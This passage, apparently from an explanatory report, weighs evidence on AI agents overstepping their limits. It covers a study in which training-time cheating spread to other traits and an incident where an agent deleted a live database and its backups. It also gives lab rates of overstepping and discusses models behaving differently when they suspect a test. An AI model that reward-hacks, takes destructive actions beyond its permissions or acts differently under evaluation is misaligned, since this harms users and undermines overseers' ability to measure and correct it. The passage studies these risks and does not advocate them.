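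The researchers largely prevented the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but mostly without developing the other traits. This supports the idea that the meaning of an act influences what else a model learns from it. The study shows that the spread can happen in realistic training, but it can't show how often, because the researchers picked vulnerable tasks and supplied the information.

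### Incidents and rates

Incidents are good evidence of what can happen and how much damage it can do. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent, reportedly working on a test version of a company's system, deleted the live database and the backups, disrupting the car-rental firms that relied on them. But we rarely know how many similar tasks ended well. If agents carried out ten million tasks a week and only one in a million caused serious damage, there would still be ten incidents a week. Small oversteps may also go unreported because users never notice them.

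Laboratory tests have the opposite weakness, because researchers know exactly how many runs they made but chose the situations themselves. Such tests are good for comparisons, such as the rise in overstepping from 0% to 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed a statement of what the agent could touch. To estimate the rate in ordinary work, we would also need to know how often that work contains a similar trap, which none of these studies measures. Agents would overstep in about one task in 290 if one task in fifty contained a trap, and in about one in 29 if one in five did. The omissions that Liu and colleagues counted in real sessions don't supply the missing figure, because not all of them were opportunities to do damage.

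Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Lim and Neo tried to avoid this by starting from real sessions, and only five of their 900 runs contained any sign that the model suspected a test. But a model could suspect one without writing anything about it. The researchers also steered each session towards trouble. Records of ordinary use would give a much better estimate. Lim and Neo note that Anthropic and OpenAI already find such behaviour by monitoring their internal use of the models, but independent researchers can't see that data.
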